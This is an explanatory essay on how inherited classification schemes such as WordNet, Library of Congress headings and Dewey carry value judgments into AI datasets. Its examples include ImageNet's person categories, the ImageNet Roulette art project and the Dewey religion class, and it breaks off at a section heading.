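# How Inherited Label Taxonomies Carry Value Judgments into Trained Models

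## Label taxonomies: what they are and why they are reused

A label taxonomy is a fixed list of categories, often arranged in a hierarchy, from which a dataset's labels come. People who build datasets for artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow this list from a source scheme, an older classification made for another purpose, such as describing English vocabulary, shelving books, diagnosing patients or counting a population. Particular people made those schemes at particular times, and some of the categories express opinions about what is good, normal or respectable. Researchers can partly measure whether those opinions reach the AI systems that learn from the borrowed lists, but part of the question is still in dispute.

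An example from September 2019 shows how a dictionary entry can become a label that a model gives to a person. The reporter Ryan Broderick gave a photograph of himself to ImageNet Roulette, a web application that labelled faces. The label it returned was "first offender", though Broderick has no criminal conviction. In BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works*, he traced the label to WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton University. The online dictionary HyperDic, which carries WordNet's wording, defines the term as "someone convicted for the first time". ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures for image-recognition research, used WordNet's entries for people as categories and attached photographs to them. The AI researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen then trained a program on those people categories alone, as they explain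 in their essay *Excavating AI*. The program found Broderick's face and returned the category that fitted it best.

*ImageNet Roulette Highlights Bias in A.I. See For Yourself* (Newcomb, 2019) reported that the application had labeled people with darker skin "wrongdoer, offender". But Crawford and Paglen built it to produce such results. Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019) called it an art project, noted that ImageNet is mostly meant for detecting objects, and reported that some AI experts thought the demonstration gave a false impression of the dataset. The case shows that a dictionary entry can become a judgment about a stranger in a photograph, but not how often this happens in systems built for ordinary use.

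### Categories, labels and hierarchies

A category is a named group into which people sort things, and a careful scheme also defines it. A label is the name of a category attached to a particular item. For example, "convict" is a category in WordNet, and it becomes a label when a person or program attaches it to a photograph. In a hierarchy, each category sits under a broader one.

Crawford and Paglen separate three layers in a set of training images: the taxonomy as a whole, the individual class (or category) and the individual labelled image. Their example is a 1998 Japanese dataset of photographs of ten women making seven facial expressions. The taxonomy depends on the assumption that a photograph of a face can show an emotion. One of the classes is "neutral", which makes sense only if a neutral face exists. Each label is a claim about one picture, for instance that the woman in it looks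 angry, although she was posing in a laboratory. A mistaken assumption in the taxonomy affects every photograph in the set, so correcting individual labels does not remove it.

Press accounts of ImageNet Roulette tended to blur the difference between choosing labels and applying them to pictures. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System* relayed the view that lab staff and online workers had put their own biases into the labels. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes a narrower task for the workers. Each received one concept, its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and some candidate pictures, and clicked on the pictures that showed the concept. A worker's prejudices could influence whose face was labeled "convict", but not whether "convict" was on the list of labels.

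### How a model learns from labels

Suppose a developer wants a program that can tell apples from oranges. The developer collects thousands of pictures of both and labels each one correctly. The model is a large set of adjustable numbers used to compute a score for each of the two labels from a picture. At first the scores are close to random. A training procedure compares them with the picture's correct label and adjusts the model's numbers slightly so that this label would score higher next time. After many repetitions, the model usually gives the right label to new pictures of apples and oranges.

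A model can answer only with labels on its list. If the only labels are "apple" and "orange", it will label a photograph of a pear as one or the other. The training procedure also treats whatever label the dataset attaches to a picture as the correct answer, with no way to check it.

Many newer image models learn from captions instead, an approach that OpenAI made popular in 2021 with its CLIP model. The developer gathers pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web, and the model learns to score a picture higher with its own caption than with another picture's caption. The model has no fixed list of categories. A user can supply categories as phrases after training, and the model picks the phrase that best fits the picture, which researchers call zero-shot classification. An old taxonomy can still enter through phrases the user copies from it, or through a list of words the developer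 uses to select the training pictures and captions.

### The main source schemes

WordNet is the scheme that matters most for image datasets. The psychologist George A. Miller started it at Princeton in the mid-1980s, partly influenced by AI experiments on how human memory stores words. Miller (1995) explained in *WordNet* that the practical reason was that ordinary dictionaries had developed for human readers, and programs that process language needed something they could use directly. The unit of WordNet is the synset, a set of synonyms that stand for one concept, usually with a short definition. The word "leaf" belongs to three synsets: "leaf, leafage, foliage"; "leaf, folio", for a sheet of paper; and one for the hinged part of a table.

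"Is a" links join the noun synsets into a hierarchy. A sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree, and a tree is a plant. Miller points out that the relation is transitive, so if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. This is useful and harmless for trees, but it also applies to labels for people. Broderick found that his own label, "first offender", leads up through "convict" and "wrongdoer, offender" to "bad person" and then "person", which implies that anyone with a first conviction is a bad person.

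Princeton's maintenance of WordNet slowed after 2006. *English WordNet 2019* (McCrae, Rademaker and colleagues, 2019) reports only one update since the 2006 version and introduces an open-source successor that anyone may propose changes to. That project continues as Open English Wordnet, whose 2024 edition removed gendered language and whose 2025 edition came out on 31 December 2025. Some of the old wording remains. On wordnet.dk, a site for browsing wordnets, the entry for "offender, wrongdoer" still has the definition "a person who transgresses moral or civil law", which puts people who break moral rules in the same class as people who break civil law.

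Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH) is a much older list, made for library catalogues. A subject heading is the standard phrase a catalogue uses for a topic, so that readers can find all the works on it together. The Library of Congress, the national library of the United States, has maintained the list since 1898 to catalogue its own holdings, and its staff review proposals for new and changed headings at regular meetings. An authority record fixes the valid form of each heading and lists its variants. The list held 382,713 headings in 2022, according to *Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH)*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO). The current edition, the 47th, uses data from April 2026, according to the Library of Congress's *About LCSH*.

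LCSH also has broader and narrower terms, and since 1987 it has marked them with thesaurus abbreviations, which makes it look like WordNet. But a narrower term in LCSH is not always a kind of the broader one. Under "Information science", the ISKO entry shows "Bioinformatics" as a narrower term, but also "Women in information science". The link means something like "a reader interested in this may want that", so a dataset builder who treated it as an "is a" link would inherit false classifications.

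The Dewey Decimal Classification assigns numbers to books. Melvil Dewey, an American librarian, published it in 1876, and the library organisation OCLC now owns and revises it. Hjørland, in *Dewey Decimal Classification (DDC)*, says its two functions are putting physical books in a linear order and searching catalogues. The scheme has ten main classes, each with room for ten subclasses, which can be divided in the same way. It divides by discipline before topic, so books about water may be classed under religion, economics, chemistry or history, depending on the field they were written for. Dewey held that no satisfactory classification of all knowledge was possible, and he gave up theoretical exactness wherever the library's practical needs required it. According to the German National Library, more than 200,000 libraries in over 135 countries use the scheme.

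Psychiatric manuals sort conditions so that clinicians, hospitals and researchers can use the same names for them. The American Psychiatric Association first published its Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) in 1952 and still revises it. The World Health Organization maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has covered mental disorders since its sixth revision in 1948. Insurers and courts also rely on diagnoses, so listing a condition in such a manual can affect their decisions.

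Governments create census categories to count people, and change them as policy changes. The US Office of Management and Budget set race and ethnicity categories for federal statistics in 1977 and revised them in 1997 and 2024. One purpose was to help agencies enforce civil rights law. In 1977 the office warned against interpreting the categories as scientific or anthropological. A dataset that copies the category names without the surrounding text omits that warning.

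### Why dataset builders reuse them

The first reason to reuse a taxonomy is coverage. Someone who wants a program to recognise "everything" needs a list of everything, and few such lists exist. Yang and colleagues, whose team includes creators of ImageNet, describe WordNet as the natural source of concepts to include. Places (scenes), Visual Genome (objects and their relations) and ShapeNet (three-dimensional shapes) also use subsets of WordNet.

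An existing taxonomy also comes with definitions. A project that pays thousands of people to sort pictures has to tell them what each category means. ImageNet gave its workers WordNet's definitions, so nobody had to write more than 20,000 new ones. A hierarchy gives developers some flexibility as well. They can train on "dalmatian" or merge all the breeds into "dog", and they can treat confusing two breeds of dog as a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a sofa.

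Reusing a taxonomy can also save money and labour. Princeton's licence for WordNet, reproduced in the Open Source Initiative's *WordNet* (2025), lets anyone use, copy and modify the database for any purpose without a fee. Librarians knew the argument for sharing long before computer scientists did. Hjørland quotes Dewey's complaint about the "extravagant duplication of work" when a thousand libraries each classified the same new book, and judges that the case for a shared scheme was administrative from the start. Dewey's argument was about the libraries' labour, not about whether readers found books more easily. Similarly, a label list that saves a dataset builder a year of work may not suit the dataset.

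The last reason for reusing a taxonomy is that it keeps results comparable, which also makes the taxonomy hard to change. McCrae and colleagues argue that researchers can compare results on tasks that use WordNet only if they share one standard version, or very few. In their first release, they corrected spelling mistakes and faulty examples but put off any change that would add or delete a synset, because other projects depended on the old set. The new version therefore had as many synsets as the Princeton one, 117,791, including two for the composer Aram Khachaturian under different spellings. They also found that resources built on WordNet had frequently copied its minor errors. A category like "bad person" can spread in the same way, without anyone approving of it.

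Defenders of LCSH answer such complaints by saying that the Library of Congress made the headings for its own collection, where they were adequate, and that other libraries chose to adopt them. The ISKO entry reports this defense and dismisses it as an excuse. It seems a fair account of what happened, though, and it applies more strongly to WordNet. A lexical database that left out insults would be a worse record of English. The people who turned WordNet's nouns into labels for photographs were using it for a job its makers had not designed it for, and they were responsible for checking whether it was suitable.

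### Value judgments, and three questions to keep apart

A category expresses a value judgment if its name, definition or place in the hierarchy implies that whatever falls under it is good or bad, normal or abnormal, respectable or shameful. The category "bad person" does this explicitly. "First offender" is a harder case because its definition states a fact that a court record can confirm or refute, and the judgment comes from the categories above it in the hierarchy. Crawford and Paglen describe nouns as lying along an axis from descriptive to judgmental, and they criticize ImageNet for treating them all alike.

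Whether a label is false is a separate problem from whether it carries a value judgment. Broderick's label was false, but if a program gave the same label to a man with one conviction, the label would be factually correct and would still classify him as a "bad person".

A reader can tell whether a source scheme contains a value judgment from its names, definitions and links, although readers may disagree about what they find. To find out whether a dataset copies that judgment, a reader has to compare the two lists of labels and check whether the dataset's builders attached any data to the relevant category. Only tests of a trained model can show whether the judgment affects its behaviour.

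A taxonomy can contain a category that a model trained on some of its labels cannot assign. WordNet lists "first offender" under "bad person", and the full ImageNet inherited both. Most research, however, has used a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, in which Yang and colleagues count only three kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A model limited to those 1,000 labels cannot classify anyone as a first offender.

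Commentary often links the wording of WordNet directly to the behaviour of current AI. Paglen, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, spoke of showing how racism and misogyny "move from one system to the next". Drawing on Crawford, Horvath (2026) writes in *Words, Spaces and Generative AI* that WordNet's way of classifying underlies the AI models in broad use today. WordNet supplied ImageNet's categories, but researchers have to measure how much of WordNet's classification survives in a model that learned from captions, because they cannot infer it from lineage alone.

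## How a category scheme expresses value judgments

To test whether a model has inherited a value judgment from an old category scheme, one must first find the judgment in the scheme. This is easy with "bad person", because the judgment is in the name. Other judgments are in how the categories are arranged, and someone reading one label at a time would miss them. Many documented cases come from libraries, because cataloguers have criticized their own tools for decades. Olson and Schlegl, in *Bias in subject access standards*, gathered 93 works on gender, racial, religious and other biases in classifications and subject headings. That count does not measure how common the bias is, because few people write articles about headings that cause no trouble.

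### Six ways a scheme can carry a judgment

Because a subject heading gives each topic a single name, cataloguers have to pick one synonym over the others. Librarianship Studies' *Controversies in the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH)* takes "Illegal aliens" as its example, a heading that critics call pejorative. The choice can be political even when neither name is an insult. Mike Olson's *Classification as Colonization* (2025) discusses President Trump's January 2025 order to rename Mount Denali "Mount McKinley" and the Gulf of Mexico "Gulf of America". A cataloguer who uses either the old or the new name as the heading takes a side, intentionally or not.

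A category's place in the scheme can express a judgment that its name does not. According to School Library Journal's *Move Over, Melvil!*, Dorothy Porter, a librarian at Howard University, found that all books by Black authors were classed under 325 in the Dewey Decimal Classification, the number for international migration and colonization, whatever their topic. That category is not offensive in itself, but putting a Black American's poems there treats the poet as a foreigner.

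Omissions are harder to spot because there is no bad label to object to. The library scholar Hope Olson argues in *Mapping Beyond Dewey's Boundaries* that classifications crowd some groups into ghettoes, scatter others across the system and exclude others completely. Until this year, Dewey had detailed numbers for Roman Catholic and Anglican liturgy but no parallel set for Orthodox liturgy. Charlotte Wells lists the Orthodox set among the additions to the 2026 print edition.

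A scheme can also divide one subject more finely than another. In OCLC's *Dewey Religion Browser*, Methodist churches have their own three-digit number, 287, while Buddhism has 294.3 and Taoism 299.514. Each extra digit marks a narrower category. A small library that cut its numbers to three digits would still separate Methodists from Baptists but would shelve Buddhism, Hinduism, Jainism and Sikhism together at 294.

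A scheme can also express a value judgment when a book fits two categories, because a printed book can stand in only one place. In the Dewey Decimal Classification's *200 Religion*, the Hebrew scriptures belong at 221, "Old Testament (Tanakh)", inside the division for the Bible. A classifier who looks under Judaism, at 296, finds an instruction to go to 221. The Koran is classed with Islam, and the Buddhist scriptures with Buddhism. There is a practical reason for the difference, since Jews and Christians share these texts and two numbers would split them up, but it leaves Jewish readers to look for Jewish scripture outside Judaism.

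Finally, a scheme can express a value judgment by leaving one group unmarked as the default. A catalogue with a heading for women in a profession and none for men treats men as the ordinary case. Dewey's 1876 religion class did this with Christianity. "Doctrinal Theology" and "Homiletical and Pastoral" meant Christian doctrine and Christian preaching, and the word "Christian" appeared only in "Christian Sects" and "Non-christian Religions". Later editors added it to most of the main headings, but the omission persists one level down. Number 231, for the Christian idea of God, is headed simply "God", whereas the heading for worship in Islam is "Islamic worship".

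### The Dewey religion class in numbers

The religion class has ten divisions. The table compares the 1876 headings with the current ones and with an arrangement that libraries may use instead. It is based on slides from a cataloguing meeting held by OCLC (2024), which owns the scheme.

| Number | 1876 | Standard order today | Optional order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Theology | Religion | unchanged |
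| 210 | Natural Theology | Philosophy and theory of religion | unchanged |
| 220 | Bible | The Bible | East and Southeast Asian and Indic religions |
| 230 | Doctrinal Theology | Christianity | Ancient, African, Native American and Australian religions |
| 240 | Practical and Devotional | Christian practice and observance | Bible |
| 250 | Homiletical and Pastoral | Christian pastoral practice and religious orders | Judaism; Christianity |
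| 260 | Institutions and Missions | Christian organizations, social work and worship | Christian moral and devotional theology |
| 270 | Ecclesiastical and History | History of Christianity | Christian social and ecclesiastical theology |
| 280 | Christian Sects | Christian denominations | Islam |
| 290 | Non-christian Religions | Other religions | Islam; modern spiritual movements |

In the standard order of the Dewey Decimal Classification's religion class, seven of the ten divisions cover the Bible and Christianity, one covers all other religions, and two are general. The count was the same in 1876. WNYC Studios' *Re-Sorting the Shelves* puts the Christian share at nine-tenths, which is right only if the two general divisions count as Christian. Counting them that way was easier to defend when 200 meant "Theology", but the numbers from 200 to 209 now cover comparative religion.

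In the same programme, the historian Wayne Wiegand, Dewey's biographer, says the class privileges Protestantism in particular. He traces this to Amherst College, where Dewey studied in the early 1870s. The numbers assigned to denominations support his claim that Protestantism is privileged. The Roman Catholic Church has one, 282, and the Eastern churches share 281 with the early church. Anglican and Protestant churches have five, from 283 to 287.

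OCLC's *200 Religion Class* presents the optional order as a way "to reduce Christian bias". The editors prepared it with Ia McIlwaine, a former editor in chief of the Universal Decimal Classification, and modeled it on a change that scheme introduced in 2000. The optional order arranges religions by region and period. It reduces the range for the Bible and Christianity from 70 three-digit numbers to 38 and increases the range for Islam from one to 18.

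The new order also reflects value judgments. Judaism still has a single three-digit number. The full schedule, *Optional arrangement for the Bible and specific religions*, also places the living religions of Black Africans and of Native Americans at 239, together with Etruscan and Sumerian religion. The problem in this version is where religions are placed, while the most obvious fault of the standard order is in the number of divisions.

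Libraries can also use 298, which is permanently free for any religion they want to emphasize. A post on OCLC's Dewey blog calls the standard schedules "Christianity-heavy" and mentions using the 210s, or everything from 220 to 280, for one chosen religion. *Suggesting an Option for DDC Class Religion (200)* (Oh and Yeo, 2001) goes further, proposing that Korean libraries compress Christianity into 220, move Buddhism to 230 and give 240 to other Asian religions. All of these are still departures from the standard order, and the changes Wells lists for 2026 do not include reorganizing the class.

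### Bowker and Star, Olson and Feinberg

Much later criticism starts from *Sorting Things Out* (1999) by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star. In *Ethics and AI Classification*, the philosopher Nahum Brown (2025) quotes their definition of a classification system as "a set of boxes (metaphorical or literal)" into which people put things so that the boxes can "do some kind of work". The same boxes may suit one job and not another. Bowker and Star hold that every category favours some point of view and silences another. They consider this unavoidable and therefore not bad in itself, but they think it makes the choice of categories an ethical one.

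Hope Olson applied a similar idea to libraries. Her book *The Power to Name* (2002) examines Dewey's scheme, the Library of Congress subject headings and the ideas of Charles Cutter, who wrote influential cataloguing rules in 1876. She argues that people with the power to name things can shape how others perceive those things. In *Mapping Beyond Dewey's Boundaries* she borrows the philosopher Lorraine Code's term "rhetorical space" for a setting in which people can discuss a topic openly and take it seriously. A topic with no proper place in the catalogue may lack such a space. One review essay, also titled *The Power to Name*, calls the book partly a polemic. Her critical reading of the schemes and their history is good evidence of their content but much weaker evidence of their effect on readers.

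Melanie Feinberg, who studies information systems, argues in *Hidden bias to responsible bias* (2007) that if no scheme can be neutral, its designers should adopt a viewpoint openly and explain it, so that users know whose view they are getting. She builds on Donna Haraway's *Situated Knowledges*, which defends what its subtitle calls "the privilege of partial perspective". Oh and Yeo's proposal roughly fits this advice, because it states plainly that it gives East Asian religions preferred treatment for the sake of Korean libraries.

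Feinberg's remedy of declaring a scheme's viewpoint can fail when someone reuses the scheme. The declaration helps only if it stays with the labels, and a dataset builder can omit it as easily as the warning that came with the US race categories.

### The case for leaving a scheme alone

The main defence of Dewey's proportions is literary warrant, the rule that a scheme should include a category because published works use it or deal with its subject. A library classification has to fit the books that libraries own, and a theoretically fair scheme that left some shelves empty and others overfull would serve nobody well. KMWorld's *Free Dewey!* makes this argument, saying that the scheme has stayed skewed because its purpose is to classify real books.

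As a rough check, *MDS 200.25* on LibraryThing, a website where people catalogue books, shows 681,242 works in the religion class. About 80 percent (548,289) are in divisions 220 to 280, which cover the Bible and Christianity, and 13 percent (88,778) are in 290. Excluding the two general divisions, the Bible and Christianity have 86 percent of the works and seven of the eight remaining divisions (87.5 percent), which is about as close as whole divisions can get.

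So the defence holds up better than many critics allow, at least for the top level and for this site's books, but it does not settle where the boundaries should go. Christian pastoral practice (250) and the history of Christianity (270) have 76,684 works between them, fewer than other religions (290) have alone. An editor could merge the two Christian divisions and give other religions a second one while still following literary warrant. Literary warrant is also based on the number of books, not believers or readers, so it reproduces any imbalance in what publishers print and libraries buy. That may be acceptable for a library, which has to shelve those books, but there is no similar reason for the categories in a dataset of photographs to follow the proportions of the book trade.

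Another defence is that readers must be able to find things. Cutter's rules, reproduced in Cridford's *Cataloguing knowledge and power* (2019), require a catalogue to let a person find a book by its author, title or subject, and to show what the library has on a given subject. If some books on a topic are under one name and the rest under another, the reader may miss some of them. This is a strong argument for having a single heading but a weak one for any particular heading, because references can lead readers from one word to another. The 2018 edition of the Library of Congress list had 362,646 references from unused terms to headings. If cataloguers swapped an offensive heading with one of its synonyms, a search for either word would still reach the same books.

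Buckland (2012) points out in *Obsolescence in subject description* that librarians describe books for future use, so they have to guess what later readers will need. Some guesses will become outdated, but frequent changes also cause problems. For example, 227 means the New Testament epistles in Dewey's standard order and Buddhism in the optional order. A reader who moves between libraries that use different orders could easily go to the wrong shelf, and libraries that share catalogue records have to mark which order a number belongs to.

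At the OCLC meeting, presenters from two public libraries that had adopted the optional order called the work easy and inexpensive. In Lawrence, Kansas, five staff members relabelled about 2,500 books, audiobooks and DVDs in one week, after a few months of preparation. Springfield, Massachusetts, had about 2,000 items to deal with across its main library and eight branches. But the presenters were enthusiasts with small religion sections, and Lawrence's 2,500 items were little more than 1 percent of its collection. A theological library would have far more to relabel and perhaps less reason to do it. Sinnett-Smith, in *Classification in Theological Libraries Today*, quotes the librarian Alissa McCulloch as saying that many of the old biases "really suited" Christian theological libraries.

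The presenters' reasons why the standard order has survived include literary warrant and the lack of a good alternative, but also inertia and "editor brain". The Lawrence project suggests that, for a small public library, the cost of relabelling is a poor excuse for keeping that order.

### Is every classification political?

Crawford and Paglen write that "all taxonomies or classificatory systems are political", and Mike Olson says much the same about library catalogues. If every scheme is political, it is not obvious how knowing this helps anyone decide which categories to remove. Brown takes up a closely related problem in Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), which criticizes ImageNet at length. He asks whether Crawford thinks anyone can fix the faults of AI classification, and finds five arguments in her chapter that support different answers.

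Three of these arguments leave room for a solution. The most optimistic is that developers could repair the categories with enough money and expertise. A more demanding one is that the prejudice is in language and institutions, so the categories will improve only as society does. The third is that it is acceptable to sort objects but not people, because (following Kant) a person is an end in themselves and not merely a thing to use.

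The remaining two arguments rule out a full solution. One, the argument from power, is that dividing the world into categories always exercises power over it. The other, which Brown calls the technical worldview argument, is that turning things into data strips away their context and reduces their qualities to quantities. Brown concludes that Crawford leans towards the argument from power, though not consistently. Crawford accepts that ImageNet's creators improved their list by removing offensive categories. She also asks who gets to choose the categories, which suggests that better choosers would produce better categories.

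The argument from power applies to every category, so it cannot by itself distinguish harmful categories from harmless ones. Brown notes that, on this view, a list with many genders produces power just as a list with two does. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the longer list. The technical worldview argument has the same problem. Crawford and Paglen apply it to "corn" as well as to "kleptomaniacs", so it does not help a dataset builder decide which categories to delete.

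The claim is still plainly true in a modest sense, since particular people made each scheme for some purpose and could have made it differently. It is a useful reminder for anyone who treats a list of labels as a fact of nature. Brown argues, without testing it, that the danger is greater with AI because people take a program's output for objective truth and cannot see who chose the labels. His contrast with libraries is fair, because anyone can look up what 290 means in Dewey, while a person whom a program has labelled may never learn that a list of labels exists.

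Crawford's more specific objections do distinguish faulty categories from others. ImageNet had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, as well as "Debtor" and "Color-Blind Person", but a photograph cannot show any of these distinctions. These labels fail as image categories whatever one thinks about power. The argument that people are different from things also distinguishes between categories. But Brown objects that it relies on the unsupported assumption that labelling people exaggerates their usefulness at the expense of their worth, and that it leaves unclear where animals belong.

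Bowker and Star's definition suggests a more practical test, asking what the categories are used for and who is harmed when a label is wrong. A mistaken "apple" label usually does very little harm. The Dewey religion class expresses a judgment that a Buddhist reader may reasonably resent, but the reader can still find the book at 294.3. If an employer or a police force relies on a mistaken "first offender" label, however, it harms the person in the photograph.

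## From WordNet to ImageNet: how dictionary entries became labels for people

The first version of ImageNet had no categories for people. Deng, Dong and colleagues announced it in *ImageNet* (2009), with 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories from twelve branches of WordNet: mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians, vehicles, furniture, musical instruments, geological formations, tools, flowers and fruit. But the team meant to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets, many of which describe people. The full dataset had 14,197,122 pictures of 21,841 concepts. According to Yang and colleagues, 2,832 of those concepts were in the person subtree, the part of the hierarchy under "person", and accounted for about 8.3 percent of the pictures.

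ImageNet's builders collected pictures of people the same way they collected pictures of whippets and sailboats. They took a noun from WordNet, searched the web for pictures of it, and paid workers to confirm which pictures showed it. Some of the value judgments in the finished categories came from WordNet, and others came from the searches and the workers.

### Choosing the nouns

In 2009, ImageNet's builders tried to keep insults out by removing every synset whose definition contained the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". Dictionary editors use these words to warn readers about usage. Yang and colleagues, some of whom built the original dataset, call the filter imperfect because it missed offensive synsets and synsets with offensive synonyms.

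The filter could catch an insult only if WordNet's editors had marked it with one of those four words. In *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, the WIRED journalist Barber (2019) reported that ImageNet Roulette had called him a cipher and a nobody, defined as "a person of no influence". That definition explains the insult in polite language and contains none of the four words, so the filter missed it. A synset also groups several words under one definition, which describes their shared concept and may not indicate that the rudest of them is offensive.

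The filter also examined one entry at a time, so it could not detect a judgment that came from the hierarchy, as with "first offender". A noun may also make a bad label without being rude. "Philanthropist" is a compliment, but a photograph cannot show whether someone gives money away.

When the ImageNet team reviewed the person subtree a decade later, it marked 1,593 of the 2,832 categories as unsafe. These included categories such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", which the reviewers considered sensitive rather than insulting, so the first filter had missed fewer than 1,593 insults.

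### Searching for pictures

For each synset, the builders entered all the synonyms into several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the builders made more queries by adding the word for a broader category if it appeared in the synset's definition. WordNet defines a whippet as a small slender dog "of greyhound type", so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The searches produced an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per synset.

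If a synonym for a category of people was an insult, this method used the insult as a search query. Search engines at that time found pictures mostly by their captions or tags, as Yang and colleagues explain in a post on the ImageNet website. A search for an insult would therefore tend to return pictures of people whom somebody had already called that name, as a joke between friends or out of malice.

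Search engines also tended to return the most distinctive pictures of a concept. WordNet's neutral definition of a Bahamian is a native or inhabitant of the Bahamas, but ImageNet's pictures of Bahamians mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Beekeepers mostly appeared with bees, and mothers with children. In these cases the stereotype came from the pictures, so checking only the list of labels would not reveal it.

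### Asking the workers

Only about one search result in ten was correct, so the builders hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. More than 50,000 workers checked over 160 million candidate pictures. Crawford and Paglen put the workers' average speed at 50 pictures a minute.

Several workers voted on each picture, and harder categories needed more votes. For every synset, at least ten workers first judged each picture in a sample, and the builders used their answers to estimate how likely a picture was to belong to the synset, given its yes and no votes. If two workers voted yes and none voted no, the estimated chance was 97 percent for "cat" but only 83 percent for "Burmese cat". Voting on each remaining picture continued until the estimate passed a fixed threshold.

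For some synsets, no picture won a majority, which Deng and colleagues took as a sign that the concept was hard to illustrate. Voting left hard-to-illustrate categories like "philanthropist" with fewer pictures, but Yang and colleagues still found many of them in the person subtree. Each synset had thousands of candidate pictures, so a few were likely to pass, and a few were enough to keep the category. Workers also tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture contains a given thing. They agreed most readily on distinctive pictures, such as the Bahamians in costume, so their votes strengthened the search engines' bias.

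Agreement among workers is good evidence for a label such as "cat", which people can check by looking at the picture. Workers who agree that a picture shows a kleptomaniac have only made the same guess, because a person's appearance doesn't show whether they compulsively steal.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether an image classifier could learn such categories. They trained it on 700 pictures from each of 143 person categories and tested it on 200 others from each. It chose the dataset's label for 55.9 percent of the test pictures, while random guessing would do so for less than 1 percent. In categories that human raters had found hard to picture, it still reached 53.0 percent, compared with 63.8 percent in the others. It scored 89 percent on "ancient", defined as a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the pictures in that category showed ancient artifacts, which some workers had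 accepted without reading the definition properly. Artifacts are easy to tell apart from living people, so a high score may show only that the pictures in a category look alike, even if what they share has little to do with the concept.

The test also exposed a problem inherited from WordNet, which has two entries for "bridegroom", one for a man who has recently married and one for a man taking part in his own wedding. Both became ImageNet categories, and the classifier was right about the first only 40 percent of the time, mainly because it confused the two. A photograph of a man in a suit beside a bride fits both senses, though a lexicographer may have good reason to separate them.

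### What the person subtree contained

ImageNet's largest person category was "gal", with 1,664 pictures, followed by "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer". Crawford and Paglen found categories for nationalities, races, jobs and hobbies, and others for character and morals, including "hypocrite", "second-rater", "unskilled person" and "nonperson". Workers were supposed to recognize a diagnosis, "schizophrenic", from a snapshot. The categories also included many racist and misogynistic slurs.

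In other cases, the judgment came from a category's position in the hierarchy. ImageNet had a category named with an outdated term for intersex people, who are born with sex characteristics that do not fit the usual definitions of male or female. It was under "bisexual", which was under "sensualist", a word for someone devoted to physical pleasure. Each link in the hierarchy means "is a", so these links implied that every intersex person is bisexual and that every bisexual person is a sensualist. Both claims are false, and the second is also a moral judgment about a sexual orientation. The first may have come from confusing two meanings of "bisexual", which in older biological usage meant having the organs of both sexes. Replacing the outdated term with a respectful one would not have corrected either claim, because the links would have stayed the same.

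Crawford and Paglen see a similar judgment in the branch for the human body, which is under "natural object" and divides adult bodies into male and female. They take this to imply that only those two kinds of body are natural. This example is weaker because "natural object" is one of ImageNet's nine top-level categories, alongside "artifact", so "natural" probably just means "not manufactured". But the branch did leave out intersex bodies, and it is fair to criticize that whatever "natural" means.

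The photographs made some of the labels look absurd. A child in sunglasses was in the category "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". A pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was a "snob", and a young woman on a beach towel was a "kleptomaniac". A doctored picture of Barack Obama in Nazi uniform was labelled "Bolshevik", which does not match the uniform. Crawford and Paglen picked these examples from more than a million pictures of people and do not estimate how many others were as bad. For a category like "snob", however, the error rate hardly matters, because a labeller can only guess from a photograph whether someone is a snob.

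### ImageNet Roulette

Few people outside computer vision had seen these categories before September 2019, when Crawford and Paglen published their essay and ImageNet Roulette spread on social media. The application's website, *ImageNet Roulette* (2019), explains that Leif Ryge developed the software for Paglen's studio using Caffe, an open-source framework for training image classifiers. The training data excluded proper nouns and categories with fewer than 100 pictures, which left more than 2,500 labels. A separate face detector located faces for the classifier to label. If it found none, the classifier labelled the whole scene.

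Many of the results were harmless. The sample on the website included "computer user", "grinner", "psycholinguist" and "nonsmoker", though the last is hard to verify from a photo. Other users received insults. Silicon Republic reported that the program labelled the technology journalist Julia Carrie Wong, who is biracial, with two slurs for Asian people. BuzzFeed News noted that Broderick and his editor, both white men, got labels unrelated to race, while the program classified many people of colour only by ethnicity.

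The labels could also change for trivial reasons. *How AI Selfie App ImageNet Roulette Took the Internet by Storm* (Gat, 2019) describes an artist whose first selfie produced a string of words for a studious person. When he took off his glasses, the program labeled him a "rape suspect". After he rearranged his hair and smiled, it labeled him a "first offender". Removing his glasses should not have changed the label this much if the program had detected anything stable about him.

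Nobody can tell from such posts whether Roulette gave some groups more insulting labels than others, because people are more likely to share a shocking label than a dull one. The apparent racial pattern may well be real, but to measure it someone would have had to upload equal numbers of comparable photographs of different groups and count the labels. The list of categories alone cannot explain the pattern, since it included "White" as well as "Black". The pictures attached to the categories may have contributed, but nobody could establish that from screenshots.

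Roulette's results depended on the program's design as well as its training set, so the website's claim that it let the training set "speak for itself" was an exaggeration. Roulette always had to choose a label, however poor the fit, and it classified faces without the rest of the photo. If the classifier had learned to recognise beekeepers by their bees, a cropped face would have given it little useful information. Paglen more accurately calls the project a provocation in *ImageNet Roulette*, a page on his studio's website. He and Crawford took the project offline on 27 September 2019, and it now exists only as an installation in museums and galleries.

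The ImageNet team was already working on the problem when the art project Roulette brought it to a much larger audience. Yang and colleagues began their review in September 2018, disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted their paper in August, before the application went viral. These dates do not support the account in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019), which presented the team's decision to delete pictures of people as a response to Roulette.

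### Michael Lyons's reply to "Excavating AI"

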